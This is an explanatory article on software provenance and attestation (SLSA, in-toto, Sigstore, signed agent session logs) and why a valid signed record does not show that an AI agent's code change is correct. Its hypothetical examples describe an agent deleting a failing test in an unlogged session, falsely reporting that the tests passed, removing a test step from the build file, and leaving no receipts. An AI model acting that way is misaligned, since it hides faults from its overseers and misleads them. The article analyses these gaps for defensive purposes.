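# Provenance and attestation of AI agents' work, and whether the work is correct

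## What a signed record is and what correct work is

In software, provenance is information about where a program or file came from, including who or what wrote it, from which sources and with which tools. An attestation is a signed statement about one exact version of a program or file. Software companies adopted both to detect tampering between the programmer's machine and the customer's. Now that AI models write a large share of new code, some engineers want every change a model makes to come with a signed record of the model, the tools it called and the account that approved the result. A computer can check the record's signature in a fraction of a second, but checking whether the change is correct takes a different kind of evidence. A correct change does what its specification and the people who asked for it require, and people easily mistake a valid record for evidence that it does.

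### How a change enters a codebase

Programmers keep a project in a repository, a store that holds every past version of its files. Most use a program called Git to manage it. A programmer saves a set of edits as a commit, which is a snapshot of the files together with an author name, a date, a short message and a pointer to the commit before it. Git accepts whatever author name the programmer's computer supplies.

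To get a commit into the main version of the project, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the changed lines and lets colleagues comment, approve or refuse. Opening one usually starts automated checks on a server, which build the program and run its tests. A test is a small piece of code that calls the program with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Many teams add a merge gate, a rule that blocks a change from entering a protected branch, such as the main version, until the checks pass and somebody approves.

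An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and looks at the output, and it repeats these steps until it stops. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions, feeds the results back to the model and usually logs what happened.

All the controls around a pull request date from a time when the author was a person, and a reviewer could later ask that person why a line was there. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog for signing agents' session logs, describes the old arrangement: "To trust the change was to trust that person." Once an agent's session ends, there is nobody to ask. The agent is also a system of model, harness, tools and servers, and a commit does not identify that system. A malicious tool or an unapproved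 model can alter the outcome without this being visible in the changed lines.

This history helps explain why a record of origin looks like a mark of quality. Among human colleagues it partly was one, because if a careful engineer with ten years on the project had written a change, that was some evidence that the change was good.

Anthropic and Google both report that AI produces most of their new code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in an amended stock-market filing that Claude accounted for more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

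These shares depend a good deal on what a company counts. After Anthropic's chief executive spoke of 90% "on many teams", Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote closer to 50% of merged lines across the whole company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure of more than 80% for May 2026, which is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. This figure is itself a provenance claim that depends on the company's records, and the company admits that its attribution has gaps.

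If nine changes in ten come from the same family of models, the label "written by Claude" does almost nothing to help a reviewer tell good changes from bad ones. Reviewers also have far more code to judge. According to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as the 2024 average. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, as Anthropic concedes, but someone or something has to review them, and the company reports that human review has become a new bottleneck. Reviewers with less time for each change have more reason to rely on whatever information the record contains.

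### The parts of a signed record

The smallest part of a signed record is the digest, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and moving one comma gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest. A digest therefore identifies one exact sequence of bytes, but it doesn't show whether those bytes make a good program.

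A digital signature ties a statement to a key. The signer has a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Signing software combines the statement's digest with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that somebody who held the private key signed exactly this statement. The signature does not establish whether the right person or machine held the key, which depends on how well its owner guarded it.

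Logs need one more device, because a log grows. In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. If eᵢ is the text of entry i and H the hash function, the digest of entry i is hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁). Suppose someone edits entry 40 in a log of 50. Its digest changes and no longer matches the copy inside entry 41. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute every entry from 41 to 50, and anyone who had noted the old h₅₀ will see that the new one differs. (Git's history works in this way, since each commit's identifier is a digest that covers the identifier of its parent.)

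This protection does not reveal events that nobody logged, because they leave no gap in the numbering. If a forger cuts off the last five entries, the remaining chain is still in order, and only someone who kept a digest that covers removed entries can detect the cut. Transparency logs, which are public append-only lists, exist partly to give outsiders such a digest.

An attestation contains the digest of the thing it concerns, a label for the kind of claim, the claim itself, and a signature covering all three. The common format comes from the in-toto project, and the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework uses it for claims about how a build service produced a file.

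For agents, the claim can cover an entire working session. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on recording agents' work, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a trace as the instructions, tool calls, tool outputs, messages and final answer of one run. Provenance, as they use the term, adds the relations among those items. They distinguish between one item influencing another and one item supporting another, which a plain log does not do. For example, a tool's output may lead to a decision without justifying it.

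### A constructed example

The following case is constructed. No company reported it.

A web service runs on three servers, and a load balancer spreads each account's requests evenly among them. The service's owner asks an agent to limit each account to 100 requests a minute. The agent writes code that makes each server count an account's requests in its own memory, refuse any after the hundredth, and reset the count every minute.

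All three servers run the same code, and each counts only the requests it receives. If an account sends 300 requests in a minute, 100 to each server, no counter passes its limit and all 300 succeed. With n servers, the actual limit is n × 100 requests per minute.

The agent also writes a test that starts one server, sends 101 requests and checks that the server refuses the last one. The test passes. A colleague's account approves the pull request, the merge gate opens, and the build service compiles the program and signs the result.

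The record of all this has four entries, all true and validly signed, even though the change is wrong. An identified agent, running an identified model in an identified harness, produced a commit with a specific digest. The test suite ran on that commit and passed. The colleague's account approved the commit at a stated time. The build service made a specific file from that commit.

If the same service ran on a single server, the change would be correct, with the same code, digest, test, approval and signatures. Nobody can tell from this record alone whether the change is correct, because that depends on the number of servers, which the record omits. The operator could add that number as a fifth entry, but a reader would still have to work out what three servers do to a counter kept in memory, and that means reviewing the code rather than verifying the record.

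The passing test influenced the approval, in Wang and colleagues' terms. It supported the claim that one server enforces the limit, which was never in doubt, but not the claim that the whole service does.

### Five questions about a change

The example comes out differently depending on which question somebody puts to it. There are five, and they call for different evidence.

| Question | Term | Evidence that answers it |
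|---|---|---|
| Who or what made the change? | Attributability | A signature, plus proof of which person or machine controls the key |
| Has anyone altered the record since its signing? | Integrity | Recomputed digests and a check of the signature |
| Does the record contain every event it should? | Completeness | An independent record of the same events |
| Are the statements in the record true? | Truth | Repetition of the reported step, or observation by another party |
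| Does the change do what people asked for? | Correctness | Tests, review or proof against the specification |

Integrity is the only question that cryptography more or less settles. To check it, a verifier needs the record and the public key but no knowledge of software. Integrity also has the clearest answer, which may be part of the trouble, since a program prints "valid" or "invalid" and a person glances at the word. Kainan and Hershman, who want companies to sign more records, say a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the payload and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the payload includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true.

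Attributability depends only partly on cryptography. A signature identifies a key, but something else has to link that key to a person, a machine or an agent. Publicly shared agent work often lacks even the signature. Amplifying's *claude code* (2026), a page about 50 public pull requests credited to Anthropic's coding agent, warns that the credits come from metadata nobody has independently verified, and that a credit can name a model without identifying the program that ran it. The approval in the rate-limit example is also hard to attribute. The entry establishes that the approval came from a colleague's account, but not whether the colleague read the code or whether another agent was using the account.

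Completeness is harder, because a missing event leaves nothing to inspect. In the design that Kainan and Hershman propose, the agent has no tool that reaches the stored logs or the signing key, and a gate blocks any change that arrives without its evidence. They acknowledge that each method of capture covers only the calls that pass through it. A gate can detect when the evidence is missing altogether, but it is less clear how it would detect that a record citing two sessions should cite three. Suppose that, in a session no collector captured, the agent had first tried its code on two servers, seen the limit fail, and deleted that test. The surviving record would be intact and every line would be true. Only a record from elsewhere, such as the model provider's bill for three sessions, would reveal the missing session.

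A statement can also be false when it is signed. Suppose the agent had ended its session by writing "each account can now make at most 100 requests a minute", and the harness had logged it. The signature would be valid even though the statement is false. The log would correctly record that the agent wrote those words, but somebody would have to test the limit itself to find out whether they are true. Wang and colleagues separate these two issues by giving every record one attribute for how a system produced it and another for how well it resists later modification. They found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces in the 71 works they reviewed, so for many of these agents even the integrity of the records is still hard to judge. They chose those works by following citations from a starting set of fifteen, and they warn that their selection may miss relevant work.

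Judging whether work is correct requires two things the record doesn't contain, the request and the program's behaviour where it will actually run. According to Kainan and Hershman, software can automatically check whether a record names an owner, whether the model is on an approved list and whether the record lists a human review, because each check compares two fields. Software can't check in this way whether a code change meets a requirement written in prose. For such questions they suggest having a language model read the session log and give a verdict, and they note that any such judge will make some errors. In the constructed case, a test that sent 101 requests through the load balancer to three servers would have exposed the mistake.

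Work can also be correct when its record is wrong. For example, a log may name the wrong model for a change that works. Kainan and Hershman argue that looking only at the outcome is not enough, because an agent may write good code but expose a password while doing so. Records can be useful without showing that the code is correct. If someone later discovers that a tool was malicious, a company with good records can find every change the tool touched, correct or not.

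Provenance can be statistical evidence of correctness. Suppose a team knows that 4% of changes from a certain model, with passing tests and one approval, later turn out to be faulty (the number is invented). If a signed record places a new change in that group, the team can use the rate to estimate the chance that the change is faulty, much as people have always used an author's reputation. But the team only knows the rate if somebody tested the earlier changes, or waited for them to fail, and counted the faulty ones. The rate also doesn't identify which changes in the group are faulty. The rate limiter, with its accurate record and passing test, would be in the same group as the changes that work.

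## How build and source attestations are made and checked

The last entry in the rate-limit record came from the build service, which compiled the agent's change and signed the result. Build services write such entries in a public format, so a customer's computer can check one without contacting the company that made the program. In this invented example, the repository is shop/gateway, the commit's digest begins with 41ab, and the compiled file's SHA-256 digest begins with 9f3c.

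### From the compiled file to the customer's check

The build service first writes a statement. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the statement's subject is the digests of the files concerned, here just 9f3c, and its predicate is the claim about them. A fixed web address, called the predicate type, identifies the kind of claim so that a program can interpret the predicate. The same format can hold a build record, a test result or a security scan.

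A customer's computer hashes the file it received and compares the result with the digest in the statement's subject. A match proves that the statement is about exactly this file, whatever its name, and the customer has to trust only the hash function for this check. A statement may list digests from several hash functions, and in-toto accepts a match on any one of them. The producer and the customer have to agree on which functions to accept, because a forger who could break the weakest one could attach a genuine statement to a different file.

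For a build, the predicate usually follows the SLSA specification, now at version 1.2. Its build definition covers what went into the build. The main field there, the external parameters, lists every input that the service's user chose. For the rate limiter, these are the repository, the branch main and the file release.yml, which lists the build commands. Another field lists what the service fetched, including commit 41ab, though SLSA requires only best effort on that list at every level. The predicate's other half, the run details, identifies the build service and can include start and finish times. No field describes what the program should do or how many servers will run it.

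The service then wraps the statement in a signed envelope. SLSA recommends the DSSE envelope format and an ECDSA signature, a common type based on elliptic curves. A valid signature ties the statement to a key, and the customer has to trust that only the build service held that key. Programmers have long signed files directly, without a statement. SLSA points out that such a signature could mean whatever the two sides had agreed on, including that the file was fit for some purpose. This may be one more reason why people read a signature as approval. An attestation states its claim explicitly, and the signature shows only who made it.

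Long-lived signing keys can be lost or stolen. Sigstore, an open-source signing project used by GitHub and the Python Package Index (PyPI), replaces them with keys that are each used for a single signing. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes the procedure. The build job creates a new key pair and gets a token from its identity provider, a short signed note that identifies the job as the workflow release.yml of shop/gateway. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks that the token is genuine and current, then returns a certificate that ties the workflow's identity to the public key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to a technical guide from Evertrust, and the job can discard the private key as soon as it has signed.

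According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature guarantees that the signer had authenticated under the stated identity at the stated time, but not that the signer had any right to the account, that they should have signed this file, or that the software is "good". The customer has to trust both the identity provider and Fulcio. An attacker who takes over one account can sign whatever that account may sign, and one who takes over Fulcio can issue certificates in anybody's name that customers' computers will accept.

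The certificate is valid for only ten minutes, but a customer may check the file years later. The job therefore sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which returns a signed timestamp. If the timestamp falls within the ten minutes, the job signed while the certificate was valid. The customer has to trust whoever runs Rekor for this timestamp, because an attacker who controlled the server could backdate a late signature.

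Finally, the customer's computer compares the record with a policy. It starts with a list of trusted build services and the highest SLSA level at which each is trusted. After checking the signature, the digest and the predicate type, it compares the repository, the build type and the external parameters with the expected values. SLSA recommends rejecting any unrecognised parameter. The expected values can come from the producer, or customers can accept the first version they receive and check later versions for differences. The rate limiter passes, which proves that the expected service built the file from the expected repository with the expected parameters, provided that the service is honest and the expected values were well chosen.

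SLSA designed these build checks against an adversary who can start builds and publish packages but cannot write to the source repository, whereas a coding agent writes to it as part of its job. SLSA also advises projects to keep their build commands in a file in the repository, so that the parameters stay the same from release to release and are easier to compare. An agent that can edit release.yml could therefore remove the test step from the build, and once the change had merged, every value in the customer's policy would still match, so detecting the change would require a check on the source.

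Finding a fault in a file after its release may not change the result either. Suppose the team tests the service on three servers after the release, sees the limit fail, and signs a statement that 9f3c is faulty. GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) explains that the company's verification tool passes a file if at least one attestation passes, and that no further attestation can reverse this. GitHub chose this rule so that nobody can block a legitimate release by attaching a malformed attestation to it. The team would have to warn its customers some other way.

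### Build levels and what they leave out

Build services differ in how hard it is to make them sign a false record, and SLSA's Build levels grade them on that.

| Level | What the build service does | What it takes to forge the record |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | Produces a record of the builder, the process and the main input, signed or unsigned | Almost nothing |
| Build 2 | Runs the build on a hosted platform, and generates and signs the record itself | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
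| Build 3 | Also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps | A vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

Level 1 mainly helps against honest mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that is missing from the official repository. Levels 2 and 3 differ in whom the customer trusts. At level 2 developers still control the environment in which the build runs, so, as SLSA puts it in an analysis from 2026, the customer is trusting each individual developer. At level 3 the customer trusts the platform. (The build steps may still report the digest of their own output. A malicious build could claim to have produced 9f3c, but its record would name the wrong repository.)

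Attestations from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, reach level 2. GitHub's attestations also reach level 2 by default, according to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*. A project on GitHub can reach level 3 by running its build in a shared workflow, but its customers must then trust whoever controls that workflow. In May 2026 attackers exploited the lack of isolation at level 2 to publish malicious packages from the TanStack project with valid attestations.

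To claim a SLSA level, a platform's operator either answers SLSA's assessment questions itself or has an auditor certify the answers. The operator need not publish what it showed the auditor, and customers can't work out the level from the platform's signatures. SLSA concentrates trust in this way by design, because examining a platform is slow, manual work, but after one examination a computer can check any number of files from it.

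SLSA also lists what its framework does not cover. A level doesn't show whether the developers followed secure coding practices, and the framework doesn't protect against an organisation that sets out to write malicious software. A level also doesn't cover the program's dependencies, so if the agent's change had added a library with no provenance, the finished file could still have reached level 3. According to the specification, level 3 ensures only "that a well-intentioned build runs securely".

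Provenance bears on correctness in one way. Reviewers and testers mostly work on source code, while customers run a compiled file, and SLSA is meant to let people apply findings about the source to that file. If somebody had tested commit 41ab thoroughly, a level 3 record would give customers good reason to apply the results to 9f3c. But the record can't make those results any stronger, and for the rate limiter the finding is that one server enforces the limit.

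### The Source Track

Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track, which grades how a commit reached a protected branch. This track is probably more relevant to agents' work than the Build Track, since an agent acts before the build begins.

Source level 1 requires only a version control system such as Git. At level 2, the hosting platform keeps an unbroken history and, with each change, signs a record of who made it and which rules were in force. Level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules. If a team requires passing tests but switches the rule off for one merge, it loses its claim to have enforced the rule continuously and has to restart that claim from a later commit. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change.

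A platform can also report the organisation's rules under labels the organisation chooses. The team behind the rate limiter might use the label ORG_SOURCE_TESTED (also invented for this example). The label would be accurate for commit 41ab, because the tests ran and passed. SLSA leaves the meaning of such labels to the organisation, so a customer would have to find out what the tests covered.

Level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to a change. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, and the two can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account, the colleague who reviews it is the only human involved, so the change needs a second human reviewer. If the agent works through an engineer's account, the record shows the engineer as the author, and the same code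 with the same single approval appears to meet the requirement. A company that wants level 4 with less reviewing therefore has a reason to let agents use employees' accounts, which would make the record of who wrote the code less accurate.

An organisation can also permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates libraries, and programs that move code between repositories. A trusted robot must be automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. A coding agent probably does not qualify, because a stranger's comment on a bug report may change what it does, but the organisation decides.

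Level 4 is also where SLSA comes closest to addressing code quality. Improved quality is one of the level's aims, but the requirement is weaker than that. Reviewers should cover at least the properties relevant to security, and the platform must show them the final version clearly. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft for a later version, lists three failures of review that the framework does not address. Two trusted people can collude, an author can trick a reviewer with code that looks harmless, and a reviewer can approve code without reading it. Finding out how often reviewers read the code they approve would require data on actual reviews.

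### Layouts for a whole sequence of steps

An attestation usually covers one step. To check a whole sequence of steps, in-toto uses layouts, which date from its first specification in 2016. A layout is a signed file in which a project's owner lists the steps, the keys allowed to sign for each step, and the files that may pass from one step to the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a "link", a record of the command and the digests of the input and output files.

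The current in-toto (2023) specification illustrates this with four people. Alice, the owner, wants Diana to write a script and Bob to package it for Carl. Carl's installer checks Alice's signature on the layout, then Diana's and Bob's signatures on their links. It then checks that the script Diana produced has the same digest as the script Bob received. Finally, it unpacks the package and compares the script inside with Diana's. If Bob had swapped the script, this comparison would fail even though his signature was valid.

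This works because each step gives the next one a file to compare. A test step often produces no such file, only a report that the tests passed. The *in-toto security self-assessment*, by two of in-toto's developers (Torres-Arias and Cappos, 2019), calls the resulting attack a fake-check. Someone who steals the test server's key can sign a false test result, and no later step has anything that would contradict it. The owner can make this harder by requiring signatures from two different keys. With agents, a false result may not require a stolen key, because if the agent's own harness runs the tests and signs the report, even a mistaken or dishonest report has a genuine signature.

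Links can also be wrong about which files a step used. The standard tool records only the files its user names, as in-toto's *Getting started* explains. A link can therefore omit files that the command read or changed and include files that the command never touched.

The in-toto specification does not aim to protect against someone who unwittingly introduces a vulnerability while following every step as designed. in-toto also doesn't check whether the layout is adequate, so a layout with no code review can still pass verification. For the rate limiter, an owner could write a layout in which the agent edits the code, a test server tests it, the colleague approves it and the build service compiles it. If each step were followed, every link would match even if the code contained a mistake that nobody had noticed.

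The layout's owner could have caught the error by adding an inspection, a command that the customer's computer runs during verification. in-toto's examples use inspections to unpack a file and look inside, but one could in principle start three copies of the service behind a load balancer, send 101 requests and check for a refusal, a test that file 9f3c would fail. The evidence would then come from running the program, and the signatures would show only that the owner had asked for this test.

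### Verification summaries

Few customers want to repeat all these checks for a program and its hundreds of libraries, and some companies do not want to publish their build records. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary attestation, in which one party runs the checks and signs the result. The summary identifies the file by digest and lists the verifier, the policy, the result (PASSED or FAILED) and the levels reached. It can also include the number of dependencies at each level. The customer checks the verifier's signature, confirms that the summary is for the right file from the right place, and reads the result.

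A summary replaces trust in many parties with trust in one verifier, and according to SLSA it gives no protection if someone has compromised that verifier. The summary doesn't have to list the attestations the verifier examined, so customers may not see the evidence behind the verdict. In one of SLSA's examples, the level is "unevaluated" and the customers still accept the file, only because they trust the verifier.

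Summaries are probably the easiest of these documents to misread. A summary for the rate limiter might consist of a digest, the word PASSED and the label SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3. To read it correctly, a manager would have to know that PASSED refers to a policy about the file's origin, and the summary gives only that policy's address.

### How a transparency log exposes tampering

Confirming that the first of a million entries belongs to a hash chain requires recomputing every digest after it. Transparency logs such as Rekor use a Merkle tree instead, so the same check takes a few steps.

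For example, a log might have eight entries with digests A to H. The log hashes the digests in pairs, so AB = hash(A, B), and likewise for CD, EF and GH. It then hashes those results in pairs to get ABCD and EFGH, and hashes these two to get a single digest, the root, which the operator signs. Changing any entry changes every digest above it, including the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For the third entry, the log supplies D, AB and EFGH. The customer hashes the entry to get C and then computes

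CD = hash(C, D)
ABCD = hash(AB, CD)
root = hash(ABCD, EFGH)

If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the tree. A proof for a tree of n entries takes log₂ n digests, rounded up, so the eight entries here took three. A log with 2²⁰ entries, about a million, needs 20 digests, which total 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier time. Suppose somebody recorded the root, hash(ABCD, EF), when the log had six entries. With eight entries, the root is hash(ABCD, hash(EF, GH)). The log supplies ABCD, EF and GH. The checker recomputes the old root from ABCD and EF, and the new root from all three. If the operator had altered the second entry after the old root was recorded, ABCD would have changed, and the operator could not feasibly find digests that produce both roots.

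That check works only if somebody has recorded the old root. Otherwise the operator can alter an entry, recompute the tree and sign a new root, and every inclusion proof for the altered log will succeed. An operator could also keep two trees and show one to customers and the other to everyone else. Each tree would be consistent with its own earlier versions, so only people who compared roots with each other would notice. Sigstore's *Security model* says that misbehaviour by Rekor or Fulcio might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs.

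Purdue University runs a monitor that checks whether Rekor remains append-only, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*. Sigstore leaves it to the owners of identities to check whether theirs have been stolen. If a thief obtained a certificate in the name of shop/gateway, Purdue's monitor would find nothing wrong, because the entry would have been added to the log properly. Only the owners of shop/gateway could recognise that they had not requested the certificate, and they would have to be checking the log to notice it.

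Many companies keep their code in private repositories, for which GitHub uses a separate Sigstore installation that has no transparency log. Builds from these repositories still get a signature and a certificate, but outsiders can't check a public log for certificates that should not exist.

Monitoring a log cannot show whether the statements in it are true. In Sigstore, a Rekor entry is one party's attestation that a piece of data existed before a certain time. If the harness had submitted the agent's false closing sentence about the limit to a log, the inclusion and consistency proofs would still have succeeded, because both depend only on the bytes. The log would only make it hard for the operator to deny later that the agent had written the sentence.

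### What publishers promise, and how many packages carry attestations

GitHub tells its users that attestations link a file to the source code and build instructions behind it, but do not guarantee that the file is secure. PyPI also warns against treating an attestation as proof that a package is trustworthy. For PyPI's sample package, the attestation proves that the file came unmodified from a particular repository on GitHub. Users still have to decide whether to trust the people who run that repository, and whether anyone added malicious or vulnerable code before or during the build.

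GitHub adds that attestations bring no security benefit unless somebody verifies them. There is little public data on how often that happens. Registries do publish when they began to support trusted publishing, part of the underlying machinery. It lets a registry accept a release from a named workflow, so the project doesn't have to store a password-like token. PyPI introduced it in April 2023, followed by RubyGems in December 2023, crates.io and npm in July 2025, and NuGet in September 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025).

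Two small counts of npm packages from 2026 differ. *I audited the top 50 npm packages*, by the pseudonymous The Crypto Donkey (2026), found provenance on six of the 50 most-downloaded packages in April, or 12%. In most of those cases a single maintainer had added it to a single package, and only the ESLint project had it on several. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* covers the 27 most-downloaded packages and implies that about 13 of them use trusted publishing. If both counts had measured the same thing on the same ranking, the top 50 would include those 13, so the total could not be six. Commit, which sells package scores, seems to treat trusted publishing and provenance as the same thing, and it dates npm's trusted publishing to 2023, two years earlier than GitHub does.

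We can infer little from either count about the millions of less popular packages, and neither measures how many users check what they download. Even by the higher count, about half of the most popular packages lack attestations, so a policy that refused every package without one would block much of what JavaScript programmers use. This gives companies a strong reason to let unattested packages through.

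### If someone could forge a signature

Every check described here assumes that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key or make two files with the same digest. The second assumption no longer holds for some older hash functions. SLSA warns that an attacker could craft a malicious file with the same MD5 digest as a harmless one, and advises verifiers to accept only functions that resist this, such as SHA-256.

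A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA, the signature algorithm that SLSA recommends for attestations, by using Shor's algorithm to compute the private key from the public one. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography specify algorithms designed to withstand such machines.

If ECDSA failed, an attacker could sign as Fulcio to issue a certificate to any workflow, then sign as Rekor to supply a matching timestamp. The result would pass every check on a customer's computer. Older records would be somewhat safer because inclusion proofs rely only on the hash function, so anyone who had kept a root from before the failure could still show that a signature was in the log by then. A failure of the hash function would do more damage, because every statement, link and summary refers to its file by digest, and a digest would no longer identify a single file.

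Projects can switch algorithms, and Torres-Arias and Cappos describe in-toto as built to allow this. Switching protects new attestations, but someone would have to re-sign the old ones while it was still possible to tell genuine records from forgeries.

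## How coding agents' sessions are recorded and signed

The build record for the rate limiter lists commit 41ab among its inputs but does not cover the session that produced the commit. The harness probably kept a transcript of that session, but anyone with access to the machine can edit the file, and the commit contains no pointer to it. Since late 2025, several engineers have proposed ways to sign what happens in a session, and some have tried to link the session to the commit. The designs differ most in who holds the signing key.

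### Agentic Process Evidence

In Kainan and Hershman's design, software attached to the agent's harness writes one log for each run. The log lists the prompts, the model's reasoning, the tool calls with their arguments and results, and the replies. The software can capture these by subscribing to events that the harness emits, reading the harness's own transcript, or acting as a proxy between the agent and its tools. When somebody makes a commit, the software uploads the logs to a registry and signs an in-toto statement. The statement's subject is the commit, and it cites each log by its SHA-256 digest.

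Before a merge or a deployment, a gate fetches the statement for the commit. It checks the signature against a list of authorised signers, recomputes the digest of every cited log and compares the statement's fields with the company's policy. If the statement is missing or a digest doesn't match, the gate blocks the change. On GitHub, however, a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" counts as satisfied, so the gate has to report a failure when it finds no evidence.

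The format requires less than one might expect.

| Document | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | Session identifier, name and version of the harness, at least one event with its time | Model, agent, parent session, the commit that the session affected |
| Signed statement about a code change | Address and digest of the commit, harness, at least one session log, accountable owner, result, start and end times | Model, tools, human reviewers, task, guidelines given to the agent |

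A statement can therefore be valid without naming the model, tools, reviewer or task, even though the design is meant to show which model and tools produced a change. A company could write a policy that rejects statements without those fields. The harness may also be unable to determine for certain which model it used. The log has separate, optional fields for the model the harness requested and the model that answered.

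The proposal's worked example also involves a rate limiter, which an agent adds to a web service that takes orders. The statement gives the result as COMPLETED. That field describes how the process ended, so it would still be COMPLETED if the limit failed as soon as the service ran on three servers. The statement also lists one person, Ada, as both the accountable owner and the only reviewer.

A signature does not prove that a session record is complete or true, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, so a reader has to trust the collector, the software that captures the session. Signing also does not prevent anyone from deleting a record. The proposal describes the system's parts but does not report on them in operation, so it has no data on how often the collector misses sessions or how often a gate would block a good change.

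Programmers often combine or reorder their Git commits before a merge, which gives each rewritten commit a new identifier and makes it harder to link evidence to a commit. Kainan and Hershman would ignore these local versions and sign evidence only for the commit that reaches the company's main branch. This works for a gate at deployment, but less well for a merge gate if the merge itself creates the final commit, because the gate would have to check the evidence before that commit exists.

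### One tool call and two possible signers

Suppose a contractor runs the agent for the web service's owner. The agent sends commit 41ab to a hosted test service, which replies that one test failed. If the contractor later claims that every test passed, whether the owner can disprove this depends on who signed a record of the call.

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, places the signer beside the agent. A wrapper intercepts each tool call, hashes the arguments, forwards the call and hashes whatever comes back. A small local service then signs a receipt:

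R = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, t, σ⟩

Here id identifies the action, tool is the function that the agent called, t is the time and σ is the signature. The receipt holds digests of the arguments and the result, so anyone using it also needs the original text. If the agent falsely claims at the end of its session that all tests passed, the owner can disprove the claim by hashing the test service's reply and matching the hash to the digest in the receipt.

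Gupta describes the receipts as "proof of what was actually executed". This is true only if nobody has tampered with the wrapper or the signing service, and in the example both run on the contractor's machine. The contractor could change the reply to "all tests passed" before the wrapper hashes it, and the receipt would still have a valid signature.

In Gupta's design, small models also check the receipts and raise an alarm when the agent departs from a written list of what it may do. Gupta tested the system in 150 episodes, but the reported results are inconsistent. Gupta writes that the system cut detection time by 12.4% compared with simple log monitoring, but the times in the table, 21.8 and 11.9 seconds, imply a cut of about 45%. The false alarm rate is under 7% in the text but 9% in the table. The agent's actions could be perfectly reconstructed from the receipts in only 85% of episodes,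 although Gupta argues that no action can go without a receipt because the signing service rejects any call that bypasses the wrapper. Gupta doesn't discuss what the receipts cannot show.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) gives the signing key to the service that receives the call. Under his Sello protocol, the agent carries a signed access token that includes the owner's public encryption key. The test service checks the token, runs the tests and writes a receipt with a status, the time, and digests of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public transparency log. The owner can later search the log for the token's digest, check the signatures and decrypt the receipts. The contractor can't forge a receipt for a passing run, because neither the contractor nor the agent holds the test service's key. The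 contractor also can't redirect the receipts by putting a different encryption key in the token, since that would break the token's signature.

The two arrangements protect the owner against different failures.

| What goes wrong | Signer beside the agent | Test service as signer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreports the reply in its closing message | The owner can prove it | The owner can prove it |
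| The contractor alters the reply before the wrapper hashes it | The receipt supports the false version | The owner can prove it |
| The test service sends a false result | The receipt supports the false result | The receipt supports the false result |
| The agent runs the tests on its own machine instead | A receipt exists if the wrapper covers local commands | No receipt exists |
| The tests start only one server and miss the fault | A genuine receipt for a passing run | A genuine receipt for a passing run |

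Figuera calls the case with no receipt the suppression attack, and regards it as the most fundamental attack that Sello does not prevent. If an agent calls no services, the log stays empty, and the owner can't tell whether the agent was idle or worked without leaving a record. This is a large gap for coding agents because they do much of their work by editing files and running commands on one machine, where no outside service is present to sign a receipt.

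Figuera lists other limits. A service can collude with the operator and sign false receipts. A log's operator can return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten will pass every check. Services also have no particular reason to issue receipts, and he puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Processing time is probably not the obstacle, since creating a receipt on his laptop took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to reach a real log.

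According to Figuera, most rival designs keep the signing key on the operator's side. In Agent Receipts the agent's platform signs, in Pipelock a separate program next to the agent signs, and in the Agent Passport System the agent itself signs. His treatment of Signet, the nearest rival, is confusing because he reports that its tool servers have signed their responses with their own keys since version 0.4, but his comparison table lists Signet as having no signing by the receiver.

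### Attesting the machine and the model

Hardware could limit what the contractor can do. Some processors have a protected area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. The processor hashes the program it loads there and signs the digest with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If Gupta's wrapper and signing service ran in such an area, the owner could check remotely that the contractor had not modified them. The owner would still have to trust the manufacturer, and somebody would have to examine the wrapper's code and publish the digest of a sound version.

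TRACE v0.2, a draft format that Kainan and Hershman summarise, combines a measurement of the running software with the model's identity, the policy in force and a digest of the tool transcript. They note that the format describes an execution but does not link it to a commit.

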